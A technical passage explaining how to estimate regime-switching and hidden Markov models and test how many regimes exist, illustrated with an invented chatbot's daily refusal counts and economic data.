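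The analyst starts with a guess at the parameters and computes the smoothed probabilities. Each day then counts partly towards one regime and partly towards the other, in proportion to those probabilities. The new estimate of regime 2's refusal rate is a weighted average:

θ_2 = (0.711 × 16 + 0.690 × 18 + 0.091 × 9) / [200 × (0.711 + 0.690 + 0.091)] = 8.25%

The same calculation with the remaining weights gives 6.10% for regime 1. For p22, the analyst divides the expected number of times that regime 2 continued to the next day, 0.76, by the expected number of times it could have, 1.40. The estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.54, while p11 barely changes. If the analyst also sets the starting probability to its smoothed value of 0.71, this round raises the log-likelihood from −10.20 to −8.20. The analyst repeats the round until the gains are negligible.

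No round of EM can lower the likelihood. Kole recommends checking this, because a fall larger than rounding error means the code is wrong. EM gets close to a solution quickly but can be slow to finish, according to *Mixture Hidden Markov Models for Sequence Data* (2017). General-purpose optimisers, which maximise the likelihood directly, are often faster at that stage. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour therefore suggest running EM first and then starting such an optimiser from the result.

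The method can recover regimes that people have identified independently. In Hamilton's 2016 survey, a simple two-regime model was fitted to US output growth without using official recession dates. Its estimates of the growth rates and the probabilities of staying in each regime were nearly the same as those calculated from the dates.

### How estimation goes wrong

EM finds a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the highest. Boldin found rival solutions for Hamilton's output model that give quite different accounts of the economy. In the one that resembled Hamilton's, with a log-likelihood of −177.73, regime 1 describes recessions. Output shrinks by 0.3% a quarter, and the regime has a 75% chance of continuing into the next quarter. In a better solution, with a log-likelihood of −175.56, regime 1 describes isolated bad quarters. Output shrinks by 2.1% in such a quarter, and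 the regime has no chance of continuing into the next.

The usual remedy is to start from many guesses and keep the best result. *Detecting disease progression from animal movement using hidden Markov models* (2025) reports 15 starts for each model. For one four-state model, all 15 finished within 0.1 of the same log-likelihood, which is good evidence, though not proof, that no higher peak exists. When full runs take a lot of computation, *Nonhomogeneous hidden semi-Markov models for toroidal data* (2023) reduces it by using many short runs from random starts, followed by longer runs from the best of them.

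Kole advises starting EM with clearly different regimes and high staying probabilities, about 0.9. *Likelihood Ratio Based Tests for Markov Regime Switching* (Qu and Zhuo, 2020) collects estimates from economic studies that are in line with this, ranging from 0.855 to 0.998 for the more persistent regime and from 0.740 to 0.997 for the other. Starting with two identical regimes is a mistake. If each regime's starting probability is its long-run share of days, every day gets the same weights, both new rates equal the overall average, and EM never separates the regimes.

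The regime labels are a smaller problem. Which regime is number 1 is arbitrary, because swapping the two refusal rates and also swapping p11 and p22 leaves the likelihood unchanged. Every peak therefore has a matching peak of equal height with the labels reversed. This does no harm in a single fit. But an analyst who fits the model a thousand times to simulated data and averages "the rate in regime 1" may be mixing high rates with low ones. Calling the regime with the lower refusal rate regime 1 in every fit prevents this, unless the two rates are so close that their order is a matter of chance.

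The most serious fault is that the normal model's likelihood has no maximum when each regime has its own standard deviation. The height of a normal curve at its centre is 1/(σ√(2π)), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. If regime 2's mean equals one day's score, that day adds another 2.3 to the log-likelihood every time σ2 falls by a factor of ten. Regime 1 accounts for all the other days, and the probability of switching into regime 2 and out again stays fixed. The "best" fit is therefore a regime that consists of a single day. *A General Hidden State Random Walk Model for Animal Movement* (2015) reports that EM can reach such a false solution in fewer than ten rounds.

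The search therefore has to exclude peaks that aren't sensible and find the highest of those that remain. A common way to exclude them is to set a *variance floor*, a minimum value for each regime's standard deviation. For an AI system, the variation between back-to-back runs of the battery is a natural choice, because no regime should be much steadier than that. Boldin also treats a standard deviation close to zero as a reason to distrust a fit, however high its likelihood.

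Binomial counts avoid the infinite likelihood, because the probability of a count can't exceed 1, but the fitted model can still contain a regime that covers a single day. Suppose a chatbot refuses 5% of prompts for 200 days, except that on one day a fault in the collecting software records no refusals at all. At a 5% rate, the probability of such a day is about 0.000035. Adding a second regime with a refusal rate of zero fits that day exactly and raises the log-likelihood by about 4, after accounting for the probability of the two switches. The analyst should check how many days each regime covers and how often the system enters it before naming it.

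### A fit always finds two regimes

Even a careful search can't show that a second regime exists, because the software returns as many regimes as the analyst asks for. A higher likelihood isn't enough either, because the two-regime model can always match the one-regime fit by setting θ_1 = θ_2, and can easily do better. For the three invented days, the best single refusal rate is 7.2%, with a log-likelihood of −8.39. One round of EM with two regimes had already reached −8.20. A model in which the chatbot alternates every day between 6.25% and 9% reaches −7.65, but three counts are too little evidence for a daily cycle.

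The regime probabilities cannot show whether the system has two regimes, because calculating them requires assuming that it does. A filtered probability of 0.95 for regime 2 means that, if the system has these two regimes, regime 2 is probably running.

One option is to test whether extra regimes improve predictions. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of reasoning and coding questions, keeping each series in one continuous conversation. They recorded whether each answer was right or wrong and fitted hidden Markov models with different numbers of states to the first 70% of each series. They then compared how well the models predicted the rest. Extra states helped for Claude's reasoning answers and GPT-5.2's coding answers. The researchers settled on three states because a fourth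 added little, but they caution against treating three as the true number.

This comparison guards against regimes that merely fit past noise, but its false-alarm rate is unknown, so an operator can't tell how often a system with a single regime would appear to have three. To find out, the operator has to know how much adding a second regime typically raises the likelihood when only one exists, and compare the observed rise with that.

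## Why the ordinary likelihood-ratio test fails, and the large-sample repairs

When only one regime exists, adding a second usually raises the likelihood by more than the chi-squared rule predicts. The 5% threshold of 3.84, which works for a change at a known date, is therefore much too low for hidden regimes.

Garcia (1995), in *Asymptotic Null Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test in Markov Switching Models*, simulated 1,000 series of 100 independent, normally distributed observations with a constant mean, and fitted each series twice, with one mean and with two means that follow a Markov chain. The likelihood-ratio statistic exceeded 10.89 in 5% of the series. The usual 5% chi-squared threshold for one extra parameter, 3.84, would have falsely indicated a second regime in just over half of the series. Counting the two probabilities of staying in each regime as extra parameters raises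 the threshold to 7.81, which would still have given false alarms in about 14% of the series.

The chi-squared rule depends on the shape of the likelihood. In an ordinary model, the log-likelihood has a single smooth peak near the true parameter values and falls away from it in every direction, and the true values are not on the boundary of the parameter space. The likelihood of a two-regime model has no such peak when the series has only one regime.

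### Three ways to write "one regime"

*Markov Regime-Switching Tests* (Carter and Steigerwald, 2011) sets out three ways a two-regime model can describe a one-regime series. In each, different parameters have no effect on the data.

| How the two-regime model reduces to one regime | What the data cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Both regimes have the same refusal rate (θ1 = θ2) | p11 and p22 |
| The system is always in regime 1 (p11 = 1) | θ2 and p22 |
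| The system is always in regime 2 (p22 = 1) | θ1 and p11 |

The last two rows assume that the system starts in the regime it never leaves. Otherwise the model describes a single lasting change.

If a chatbot refuses 5% of prompts in both regimes, every possible series has the same probability whether p11 is 0.95 or 0.5. The transition probabilities have no meaning when the regimes are the same, so more data can't help estimate them. Econometricians call this form of *identification failure* Davies's problem, after a 1977 paper by the statistician Robert Davies.

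The fitted values of p11 and p22 then depend on accidents in the data. If high counts cluster, the best fit has persistent regimes, and if high and low counts alternate, it has regimes that switch almost daily. An analyst who fixed both probabilities in advance would be checking for one pattern, but maximising over them amounts to checking for many patterns and keeping the one that fits best. The statistic is therefore the largest of many related statistics, which is one reason its typical value is so high.

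The other two rows of the table involve a *boundary*, because a probability can't exceed 1. The chi-squared rule assumes that an estimate can miss the true value in either direction. When the true value is 1, an estimate that would otherwise have gone higher stops at 1, and the second regime adds nothing to the likelihood. In the simplest such problem, this makes the statistic exactly zero in half of all samples, so it can't follow a chi-squared distribution.

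Near θ1 = θ2, the fitted model has two similar regimes that may both be common. Near p11 = 1, it can assign almost every day to one regime and a few extreme days to a very different one, as with the software fault that recorded no refusals. Carter and Steigerwald note that people often blame false alarms on a few such extreme values. A test that allows for these values needs a higher threshold.

Many tests avoid the boundary by keeping both staying probabilities a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2018), in *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models*, trace this restriction to earlier work on a simpler version of the problem, in which the analyst knows both regimes' parameters. That work showed that the test statistic grows without limit as the series gets longer, so no fixed threshold could keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. Under the restriction, the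 model can't include regimes that last a very long time.

### Why the score is zero

The *score* is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a parameter. Ordinarily, the score at the null can be positive or negative depending on the sample, and its size measures the evidence against the null. But for the gap between two regimes, the score at the null is zero in every sample.

To see why, let π be the long-run share of days in regime 1 (not the number 3.14), and let θ be the average refusal rate. Then move the two regimes apart in a way that keeps the average fixed:

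θ1 = θ + (1 − π)d

θ2 = θ − πd

The gap between the two regimes' rates is d. In the invented chatbot, θ is 6.67%, π is 2/3 and d is −5 percentage points, which together give the rates of 5% and 10%.

Let f(y; θ) be the probability of a day's count y at rate θ, with f′ and f″ its first and second derivatives with respect to θ. Ignoring the earlier days for now, the probability of the count under two regimes is

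π·f(y; θ1) + (1 − π)·f(y; θ2)

Expanding both terms around θ gives the first-order part

f′ × [π(1 − π)d − (1 − π)πd] = 0

Raising the rate on some days and lowering it on the others has effects that cancel exactly. The second-order part doesn't cancel:

½f″ × [π(1 − π)²d² + (1 − π)π²d²] = ½π(1 − π)d²f″

The probability of the count therefore changes only in proportion to d², so the likelihood has zero slope in d at d = 0, whatever the data. This is why EM never separates two regimes that start out identical, and why tests that use only the slope at the null fail.

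The order of the days adds a second source of evidence. Write r = p11 + p22 − 1, which measures how persistent the regimes are and equals 0.85 for the invented chatbot. Let u_t = f′/f for day t, which for a normal or binomial measurement is proportional to the day's deviation from its mean. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that a small gap multiplies the probability of day t's measurement, given the earlier days, by approximately

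1 + ½π(1 − π)d² × [f″/f + 2·Σ r^(t−s)·u_s·u_t]

where the sum runs over all earlier days s. The f″ term measures whether single days are more spread out than one regime would predict. The sum measures whether high days tend to follow high days and low days follow low ones, with less weight on days further apart.

### How ordinary parameters absorb the evidence

Either source of evidence can disappear. If the measurement is normal with an unknown mean μ and variance v, its density has a special property:

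∂²f/∂μ² = 2·∂f/∂v

The spread term, ½π(1 − π)d²f″, then equals π(1 − π)d²·∂f/∂v, which is the effect of raising the variance by π(1 − π)d². Suppose an AI system's average score is 70 in one regime and 72 in the other, each regime covers half the days, and the noise has a variance of 9. Switching adds ½ × ½ × 2² = 1 to the variance. A one-regime model with an average of 71 and a standard deviation of 3.16 instead of 3 fits this extra spread just as well.

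If the regimes are also independent from day to day, r is zero and the sum disappears too. The remaining evidence is in the d³ term, which reflects asymmetry, and the d⁴ term, which reflects tail thickness. The evidence from asymmetry disappears when the two regimes cover equal shares of days, and it can also disappear when each regime has its own variance, because differences in variance can produce the same asymmetry.

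A carry-over coefficient, which lets today's value depend on yesterday's, absorbs some of the evidence from ordering. Qu and Zhuo show that once the model includes this coefficient, the correlation between neighbouring days no longer helps to detect a switching mean, and only longer patterns do. In their formula, neighbouring days supply a fraction 1 − r² of the evidence from ordering, so the analyst loses 28% of it at r = 0.85 and 91% at r = 0.3. Short-lived regimes are therefore very hard to distinguish from ordinary carry-over.

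The opposite problem arises with one yes-or-no answer a day. The probability of a refusal is θ and the probability of a reply is 1 − θ, both straight lines in θ, so f″ = 0. A system that refuses 5% of the time on two-thirds of days and 10% on the rest produces single answers exactly like those of a system that always refuses 6.67%. Regimes can then show only through serial dependence. For answers k days apart, the covariance is

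π(1 − π)d²·r^k

For the invented chatbot, the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.0076. That correlation would reach two standard errors after about 70,000 days of data.

The same regimes are much easier to detect with 200 prompts a day. The correlation between neighbouring daily counts is 0.55, and their standard deviation is 5.9, compared with 3.5 under a constant rate of 6.67%. But a disturbance that affects all of a day's prompts, such as a fault in the collecting software, also widens the spread. If the analyst adds an over-dispersion parameter to the one-regime model, that parameter accounts for much of the extra spread, as the variance does in the normal model. The correlation between neighbouring days is harder to explain without regimes, provided that the disturbances don't persist from one day to the next.

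### Regime probabilities that depend on every earlier day

Finding the statistic's distribution also requires knowing how each day's regime probability responds to a small change in the parameters. That is difficult because the Hamilton filter calculates each probability from the previous one, so a change in θ2 affects today's probability through every earlier day. Qu and Zhuo found that the problem simplifies at the null. When θ1 = θ2, a day's count gives no information about the regime, so the filtered probability of regime 2 equals the predicted probability a_t. The filter reduces to

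a_(t+1) = (1 − p11) + r·a_t

If a_t starts at its long-run share, it stays there. Its derivative with respect to θ2, written D_t, follows an equally simple rule:

D_(t+1) = r·D_t + r·π(1 − π)·u_t

Each day adds a new contribution and multiplies the earlier ones by r. At r = 0.85, about a fifth of a day's contribution remains after ten days. Because r lies between −1 and 1, old contributions shrink toward zero, and standard large-sample theorems apply.

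### How slowly small gaps become visible

The zero score makes small differences between regimes unusually hard to detect. In an ordinary problem with T days of data, the error in an estimated gap d shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many days. When the evidence depends on d², the error in d² shrinks at that rate instead. The smallest detectable d then shrinks only as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 2⁴ = 16 times as many days. If the evidence depends on d⁴, the smallest detectable d shrinks as T^(−1/8), and halving it takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many days.

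| Situation | Evidence depends on | Smallest detectable gap shrinks as | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a known date | d | T^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Persistent regimes, or daily counts from several prompts | d² | T^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Normal scores, no persistence, unequal shares, one variance | d³ | T^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Normal scores, no persistence, equal shares or separate variances | d⁴ | T^(−1/8) | 256 times |

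Kasahara and Shimotsu derived the T^(−1/8) rate, which applies only to normal measurements whose regimes are almost uncorrelated over time. If 100 days were enough to detect a four-point gap in that situation, a two-point gap would take 25,600 days, or 70 years. With persistent regimes and the same 100-day baseline, it would take 1,600 days. These rates describe how the required number of days grows as small gaps shrink in long series, but they don't give the number required for any particular gap.

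An operator can also use these rates to decide where to spend money. Sending four times as many prompts a day halves the noise in the measured rate, which helps as much as doubling the gap. In the T^(−1/4) case, getting the same improvement from the original battery would take 16 times as many days. Extra prompts help less if disturbances shared by the whole battery cause most of the noise.

### Hansen's bound

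The econometrician Bruce Hansen published the first test designed for these difficulties in 1992. Instead of finding the statistic's distribution, Hansen found a limit on how large it could plausibly be. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour explain the argument. Take any fixed values for the second regime's parameters and the transition probabilities, and call them α. The gain in log-likelihood over the one-regime model has two parts:

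gain(α) = expected gain(α) + chance deviation(α)

If the null is true, the expected gain is never positive, because on average no model has a higher log-likelihood than the true one. The actual gain therefore can't exceed its chance deviation from the expected gain. This holds for every α, so the largest gain can't exceed the largest chance deviation. Hansen divided the gain and the deviation by their standard deviation at each α, so that values at different α would be on the same scale. He then simulated the distribution of the largest scaled deviation to get a threshold.

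The argument holds even if the score is zero and the transition probabilities aren't identified. But the threshold comes from a bound, so it can be too high, and the test then misses real regimes. The test also takes a lot of computation. If the mean and variance both switch, α has four components, and a grid with 20 values for each has 160,000 points. The analyst has to refit the remaining parameters at every point.

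### Garcia's thresholds

Garcia (1998) wanted a threshold rather than a bound. The method calculates the likelihood-ratio statistic with the two transition probabilities fixed, repeats this over a range of probabilities, and takes the largest value. If the score were not zero, the statistic at each fixed pair would follow a chi-squared distribution, and simulation could give the distribution of the largest value.

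However, the score is zero, and Garcia avoided this problem with an assumption. If regime 1 has a long-run share of 70%, the calculation treats 70% of the days as definitely belonging to regime 1 and the rest to regime 2. Garcia argued that the filter tends to sort days this way in a finite sample, even when there is only one regime. He acknowledged that the true score is still zero in a very long series and used simulations to check the result.

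For two means and independent noise, the theoretical 5% threshold was 10.18, close to the 10.89 found in the simulated series. But the theoretical threshold depends on the allowed range of the long-run share. It is 10.18 for a range of 0.01 to 0.99 and 8.60 for a range of 0.15 to 0.85. Garcia chose the range that agreed better with the simulations, so the threshold didn't come from theory alone. Qu and Zhuo later showed that Garcia's theoretical distribution generally differs from the correct one.

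Even so, the higher thresholds changed the conclusion drawn from Hamilton's well-known switching model of US output. Its likelihood-ratio statistic against a one-regime model is 4.81, which is significant at about the 3% level under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Garcia's 5% threshold for the same model is 8.59, and a one-regime series would produce a statistic of 4.81 or more about 27% of the time. The data therefore give little evidence for a second regime, though they don't rule one out. Hansen's bound had led to the same conclusion.

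### The mixture test of Cho and White

In 2007 Jin Seo Cho and Halbert White removed the recursive probabilities by ignoring the order of the days. Their test treats each day's regime as an independent draw, with the same probability π of being regime 1 every day, so the two-regime model becomes a *mixture* of two distributions. This let them cover all three ways of writing "one regime", including the boundary cases that Hansen and Garcia had left out.

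The resulting threshold is the largest value a random curve would plausibly reach across all the means the second regime might have. For normally distributed measurements, Carter and Steigerwald show that the threshold doesn't depend on which explanatory variables the model includes. The analyst only has to specify how many standard deviations could separate the two regimes, then look up the threshold in a table.

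The test uses the shape of the data's distribution but ignores the order of the observations, so it loses much of the information when regimes last for weeks. It can't work at all with one yes-or-no answer a day, because a mixture of two refusal rates then produces the same distribution as a single average rate.

Carter and Steigerwald also objected that if the model includes earlier outcomes as predictors and the regimes follow a Markov chain, the estimates don't approach the true values however long the series is. Yesterday's refusal rate is related to today's partly because yesterday's regime helps predict today's. If the model treats the regimes as independent, its estimate of the direct effect of yesterday's rate on today's wrongly includes that connection. The problem doesn't arise in a series with one regime, so it affects the test's ability to detect real switching more than its false-alarm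 rate. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour left the test out of their software because of this objection.

### The test of Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger

Marine Carrasco, Liang Hu and Werner Ploberger proposed a test in 2014 that doesn't require fitting a two-regime model. It uses the bracketed expression from the expansion above, which depends only on the one-regime fit and on r. As Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour describe it, the analyst computes the expression for every day, removes the part that a change in the one-regime parameters could explain, adds up the remainder, and divides by its standard deviation. The analyst repeats this for many values of r. The test statistic comes from the largest result or from a weighted average of all of them, and the threshold comes from simulating the fitted one-regime model.

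The test usefully avoids the two-regime fit, which can stop at a merely local maximum of the likelihood or produce a regime that covers a single day. For measurements that aren't normal, Kasahara and Shimotsu show that the test uses the same score as the likelihood-ratio test, so in long series both use the same evidence about small gaps between regimes.

For normal measurements, the test has little power to detect regimes that don't persist. The variance absorbs the spread term, leaving only the sum over earlier days, which is close to zero for such regimes. Asymmetry and thick tails would still reveal them, but these come from the d³ and d⁴ terms, which the test leaves out. The test therefore has the opposite weakness to the mixture test. It is also a test for any random variation in the parameters, so a rejection alone doesn't show that the system has two distinct regimes.

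### Qu and Zhuo's SupLR test

Qu and Zhuo (2021) derived the large-sample distribution of the likelihood ratio itself, with the Markov structure included. Their statistic, *SupLR*, is the largest likelihood ratio over transition probabilities p11 and p22 that each lie between ε and 1 − ε and sum to at least 1 + ε. They suggest ε = 0.02.

Because the score is zero, they expand the log-likelihood to the fourth order in the gap. The second derivative then does the job that the slope does in an ordinary test, and the fourth derivative does the job of the second. If only one parameter switches, the statistic behaves in long series like

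[max(0, largest value of Z)]²

where Z is a random curve over the permitted values of p11 and p22. At each point Z has a standard normal distribution, and nearby points are closely related.

To find the threshold, the analyst fits the one-regime model and sets up a grid of transition probabilities. The fit determines how strongly the values of Z at different grid points are related. The analyst then simulates thousands of curves of Z over the grid with those relationships, computes the test statistic for each, and takes the value that only 5% of the statistics exceed.

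The basic approximation needs another correction when the mean of a normal measurement switches. If p11 + p22 is close to 1, the regimes hardly persist and the main term almost vanishes, so the approximation gives too many false alarms. Qu and Zhuo correct this by adding terms for asymmetry and tail thickness, which they derive from sixth- and eighth-order expansions. Their test combines these terms with evidence from the order of the observations, which lets it avoid the weaknesses of both earlier tests.

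Qu and Zhuo applied the test to US output growth from 1960 to 2014 and to many shorter periods, and consistently found evidence for two regimes. Garcia used an older and shorter series, a different model and a different test, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the later result shows that a failure to reject the null in 1995 was weak evidence for a single regime.

For AI monitoring, the main limitation is the restricted range of staying probabilities. With ε = 0.02, no regime in the fitted model can be expected to last more than 50 observations. If a provider replaces its model about every three months, the daily staying probability is about 0.989, which is outside the range. A rejection would still be valid, but the fitted model would switch more often than the real system and would miss some of the evidence. Measuring weekly would lower the staying probability to about 0.92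 but would miss short spells. Qu and Zhuo acknowledge that some published estimates for economic data are also too close to 1 for their range. Their test can also compare only one regime with two.

### Kasahara and Shimotsu's bootstrap

Kasahara and Shimotsu extended the theory to testing any number of regimes against one more. When the null is two regimes and the alternative is three, the extra regime could come from splitting either of the original two. Each split has its own identification failure and zero score. In long series, the statistic behaves like the larger of two random quantities, one for each split.

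Calculating that distribution directly is laborious, so Kasahara and Shimotsu recommend a *parametric bootstrap*, which means simulating new series from the fitted null model:

1. Fit the smaller and the larger model to the real series and calculate the likelihood-ratio statistic.
2. Simulate many series of the same length from the fitted smaller model.
3. Fit both models to each simulated series and calculate its statistic.
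4. Take as the p-value the share of simulated statistics that exceed the real one.

The simulated series have the same identification failures as the real one, so the analyst doesn't need a formula for how those failures affect the test. Kasahara and Shimotsu prove, for a null of one regime, that the bootstrap threshold approaches the correct one as the series gets longer and the number of simulations grows. They say the proof extends to nulls with more regimes. The result also covers hidden Markov models, including the binomial model for refusal counts if that model satisfies their technical conditions.

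The proof requires transition probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1. In their application, Kasahara and Shimotsu used limits of 0.05 and 0.95, which cap a regime's expected duration at 20 observations. The invented chatbot's regime 1 is exactly at that cap. When the variance can switch, they also set a variance floor at 1% of the one-regime standard deviation and add a penalty that discourages very small variances.

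The bootstrap also treats the estimated one-regime parameters as if they were the true ones. The resulting error vanishes in very long series, but the theory doesn't establish how large it is after 60 or 200 days.

### When a bootstrap gives the wrong threshold

Qu and Zhuo show that the distribution of the likelihood ratio depends on which parameter can switch, on the values of the parameters that can't, and on how the predictors are related to past outcomes. A bootstrap reproduces the right distribution only if its simulations preserve all of these.

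The *fixed-regressor bootstrap* can reject a true null too often when the predictors include past outcomes. It simulates new outcomes but keeps the recorded values of the predictors, which is valid in tests for a single structural break. Suppose today's refusal rate depends on yesterday's. In the real process, a chance rise today also raises tomorrow's predictor, but keeping the recorded values breaks that link. In an example by Qu and Zhuo with 250 observations, a test with an intended size of 5% rejected a true null 10% of the time, and one with an intended size of 10% did so 21.8% of the time. The over-rejection was no smaller with 500 observations.

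The remedy is to simulate each day from the simulated day before it. If other predictors, such as the mix of user requests, respond to past refusals, the analyst also needs a model that generates those predictors.

### Why information criteria are not a substitute

Many analysts choose the number of regimes with an *information criterion*, which penalizes each extra parameter. The Akaike criterion, AIC, selects the larger model if the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 2 per extra parameter. For the Bayesian criterion, BIC, the threshold per extra parameter is the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or about 5.5 for 250 observations.

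The AIC and BIC penalties don't account for the unusual distribution of the likelihood-ratio statistic. A second regime adds three parameters, a second mean and two transition probabilities, so AIC selects the two-regime model when the statistic exceeds 6. In Garcia's simulations of series with a single regime, the statistic exceeded 6 about a quarter of the time. With 250 observations, the BIC threshold for the same three parameters is 16.6, which is higher than any of Garcia's 1% thresholds for models with one variance, so an analyst using it would miss many real regimes. If the analyst counts only the second mean, because the transition probabilities have no meaning under the null, the BIC threshold falls to 5.5 and false alarms become common.

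BIC's error rate also depends on which parameter is allowed to switch. Qu and Zhuo simulated 5,000 series of 250 observations from a one-regime model with carry-over. BIC wrongly found switching in 12.5% of them when the alternative model let the intercept switch, but in only 2.4% when it let the carry-over coefficient switch. The rates differ because BIC applies the same penalty in both cases even though the likelihood-ratio statistic has a different distribution in each.

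The methods can disagree on real data. Kasahara and Shimotsu analysed the growth of US output per person from 1960 to 2014. With one variance for all regimes, BIC selected one regime, AIC selected three and the bootstrap test selected four. When each regime had its own variance, BIC selected two regimes, and both AIC and the bootstrap test selected three. The additional regimes in the four-regime model mainly describe the fall and recovery around the 2008 financial crisis. Even a valid test can therefore count a single unusual episode as a regime, and the number of regimes it finds depends on which parameters the analyst lets differ between regimes.

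## Monte Carlo tests that do not need identification

Kasahara and Shimotsu's proof covers very long series, but an operator may have only 60 daily measurements. A *Monte Carlo test* also simulates series from the null, and its justification, an argument about ranks, holds for a series of any length.

### Ranking the observed statistic

Suppose for now that the analyst knows the one-regime model completely, including its parameters. The analyst computes the likelihood-ratio statistic from the real series, simulates N series of the same length, and computes the statistic for each of them in the same way. If the null is true, the real series is simply one more draw from the model. Its statistic is then equally likely to be the largest of the N + 1 values, the second largest, or any other rank. The p-value is

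p = (number of simulated values at least as large as the observed one + 1) / (N + 1)

The added 1 counts the observed statistic. With 19 simulations, p equals 0.05 only if the observed statistic is the largest of the 20, which happens one time in 20 when the null is true. A test that rejects at p ≤ 0.05 therefore has a size of exactly 5%.

Dufour (2006), in *Monte Carlo tests with nuisance parameters*, shows that a test at level α with N simulations has size equal to the whole-number part of α(N + 1), divided by N + 1. At the 5% level, the size is 5% with 99 simulations and 5/101, or 4.95%, with 100. With 18 or fewer, the p-value is always above 0.05, so the test never rejects.

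The argument doesn't depend on any property of the likelihood ratio. The statistic's distribution can be far from chi-squared and need not converge as the series gets longer. Poor maximisation doesn't distort the test's size either. If EM tends to stop at a lower peak on the real series, it has the same tendency on the simulated ones, so under the null the observed statistic is still equally likely to take any rank among the simulated statistics.

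The analyst has to fit the real and simulated series in the same way. Fitting the real series from 30 starting points and each simulated series from only one tends to make the simulated statistics too low, which causes too many false alarms. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour's software uses the same number for both by default.

### What more simulations buy

The test's size is already exact with 19 simulations. Running more makes the result depend less on the random draws and usually adds some power.

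Dufour shows how to calculate how much a Monte Carlo test's result depends on luck in the simulations. If an unlimited number of simulations would give a p-value of 0.01, each simulated statistic has a 1% chance of exceeding the observed one. At the 5% level, a test with 19 simulations rejects only if none of them exceeds it, which has probability 0.99¹⁹, or 83%. With 99 simulations, up to four may exceed it, and the test rejects 99.7% of the time. If an unlimited number of simulations would give a p-value of 0.10, the test should not reject, but it does so 14% of the time with 19 simulations and 2.5% of the time with 99.

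A small number of simulations also limits how strong the evidence can look. In one demonstration, Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour simulated a pair of related series with two regimes and tested them against a one-regime null, using 19 simulations. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 82.6, far above the 99th percentile of the simulated values, 15.8, but the p-value was still 0.05, the lowest possible with 19 simulations. They recommend 99 simulations for real work, and Dufour and Luger cite evidence that using more than about 100 adds little power.

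### Ties

The exact result assumes that no two statistics are equal. This is safe for continuous measurements, but a statistic computed from counts can take the same value in several series. Likelihood ratios can also tie at exactly zero when the second regime does not improve the fit.

Suppose that, under the null, a statistic equals 1 in 10% of series and 0 in the rest. If an analyst counts only the simulated values *above* the observed one, an observed 1 always gets the smallest possible p-value, and the test rejects a true null 10% of the time. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour's published formula counts this way, which makes no difference without ties but can reject a true null too often with them. Dufour counts values *at least as large* as the observed one, which gives an observed 1 a p-value of about 0.10. With many simulations, the test then hardly ever rejects at the 5% level, so it avoids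 excess false rejections but loses power.

Dufour breaks ties at random. The analyst draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the N + 1 statistics, and among equal statistics the one with the larger random number ranks higher. This makes all ranks equally likely again. In the example, the test rejects about half the time when the observed value is 1, which brings the size back to 5%.

Random tie-breaking can lead two analysts with the same data to different verdicts. Suppose that one of 19 simulated values equals the observed value and none is larger. The p-value is then either 0.05 or 0.10, depending on the random draw. An auditor who uses random tie-breaking should fix the random seed before seeing the data, and can report the safe p-value, here 0.10, next to the randomised one.

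### The local test

The analyst usually doesn't know the parameters of the one-regime model. For normal measurements without carry-over, the analyst can simulate with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the test is still exact. This works because shifting or rescaling the whole series changes both log-likelihoods by the same amount, so the likelihood ratio stays the same, as long as any variance floor is rescaled too. But if today's value depends on yesterday's, the distribution of the likelihood ratio depends on the strength of that dependence. With refusal counts, it depends on the refusal rate.

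The *local Monte Carlo (LMC) test* of Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour simulates series from the null model at its estimated parameters and refits both models to each series. Kasahara and Shimotsu's bootstrap follows the same steps, but the LMC test computes p from the ranking formula, which also counts the observed statistic.

The bootstrap and LMC tests differ mostly in their justification. The bootstrap proofs require transition probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1 and a large number of simulations, because the simulations must approximate a limiting distribution. The LMC test works with a fixed number of simulations, N, and doesn't require a limiting distribution to exist.

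It needs a long series so that the estimated parameters are close to the true ones. It also needs the distribution of the statistic to change smoothly with the parameters. If the distribution jumps at some parameter value, a tiny error in the estimate can give the wrong threshold, however long the series is. Dufour warns that this condition can be hard to check.

### The maximised test

The *maximised Monte Carlo test*, or MMC test, avoids relying on an estimate by trying every parameter value that the null allows:

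1. Compute the likelihood-ratio statistic from the real series, as before.
2. Draw the random noise for N series once and keep it.
3. Pick candidate values for the null model's parameters, use them to turn the stored noise into N series, and compute the p-value.
4. Search for the candidate with the largest p-value.
5. Reject the null only if this largest p-value is at most 0.05.

The test's false-alarm rate never exceeds 5%, whatever the length of the series. If the null is true, the true parameters are among the candidates, and series simulated at those parameters come from the same process as the real one. The p-value at those parameters is therefore at most 0.05 no more than 5% of the time. The test uses the largest p-value across all candidates, which can't be smaller than this one, so it is at most 0.05 no more often. The false-alarm rate can be well below 5%, and because the test uses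 the largest p-value, it misses more real regimes than the LMC test.

Finding the maximum p-value is the hard part because, with the noise fixed, a small change in a parameter usually changes no ranks. The p-value stays flat and then jumps by 1/(N + 1), so optimisers that follow a slope get stuck. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour recommend methods that don't need a slope, such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that it can escape a local peak. Drawing new noise for each candidate would make the search less reliable, because it would favour candidates that got a high p-value by chance.

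With 99 simulated series and 1,000 candidates, the analyst has to fit the two-regime model 99,000 times, each time from several starting points. The guarantee holds only if the search reaches the true maximum. If it stops short, the reported p-value is too small.

It is therefore sensible to run the LMC test first. The estimated parameters are one of the MMC candidates, so the largest p-value is at least as high as the LMC p-value. If the LMC test doesn't reject, the MMC test can't reject either, and there is no need to run it. (Strictly, this requires both tests to use the same noise. With separate draws, a borderline result could go either way.)

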